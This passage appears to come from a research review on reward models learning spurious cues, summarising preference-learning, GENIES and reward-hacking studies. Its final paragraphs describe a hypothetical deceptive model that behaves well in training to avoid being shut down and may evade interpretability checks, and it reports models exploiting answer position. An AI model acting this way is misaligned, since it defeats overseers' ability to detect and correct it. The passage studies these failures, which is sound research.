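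A learned reward can be wrong in a more systematic way. In preference learning, people compare pairs of recorded episodes, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. An agent then trains on the model's scores. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) study reward models that learn spurious cues in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In one of their tasks, an agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and becomes calm when the agent stops. If the recorded agents go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success. A reward model that has learned this cue will also reward an agent for standing still away from the goal. Minimax-regret training would not correct the error, because it would measure regret with the same faulty reward.

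In IMPEC, people compare the episodes expected to reveal most about the reward model. The method keeps these episodes ranked by preference, so placing a new episode among 32 others determines how it compares with all of them, yet takes only about five comparisons if the answers are reliable.

IMPEC roughly doubled the average score on two tasks in which the agent had to cross lava, from 8.70 to 17.65 on the first and from 3.51 to 7.21 on the second. In the second task's training data, the goal was in its usual place 90% of the time, leaving some exceptions to learn from. The methods differed mainly in how often the reward model learned the spurious goal. Every method did poorly when the agent had to find a particular door. With only five runs per task, the authors describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

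### Evidence from language models

Reward models for language can fail in the same way. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained models to judge which of two responses better follows an instruction, then tested them on different kinds of instruction. A model trained on Python programming tasks judged US history questions with 84% accuracy, which suggests that it had learned to assess instruction-following in general, but more targeted tests contradicted this. For example, when a prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying the instruction, the models often preferred the disobedient response. Clymer and colleagues attribute this to a preference for responses that resemble ordinary internet text. Even methods that drew on the models' internal representations scored near or below chance on six of the 15 hardest shifts. Scores from 2023 models are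 weak evidence about current ones, but the ambiguity lay in the training data, and a larger model alone would not remove it.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a close counterpart of CoinRun. The training questions and answers were factually and logically correct, but the correct answer could be identified by its position. The language model learned to choose answers by position, and its behaviour also changed on kinds of data it had never trained on. Shuffling the answers would remove this cue, but the developer would have to think of the cue first.

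A harder case is a model that can tell whether it is in training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a language model as a mixture of policies and argues that reinforcement learning should favour those that earn the most reward on the training tasks. Two policies that behave identically on those tasks earn the same reward, even if they behave differently elsewhere. The paper also predicts that more capable models will be better at noticing differences between training and deployment. Shah and colleagues describe the extreme case, a hypothetical model that behaves well in training because it would otherwise be shut down.

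For a deceptive model, being in training is the spurious cue. An adversary that generates new training situations may never expose the deception, because the model could recognize each situation as training. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest using interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation, to select models that produce good outputs for good reasons. They add that a deceptive model might learn to evade these techniques too.
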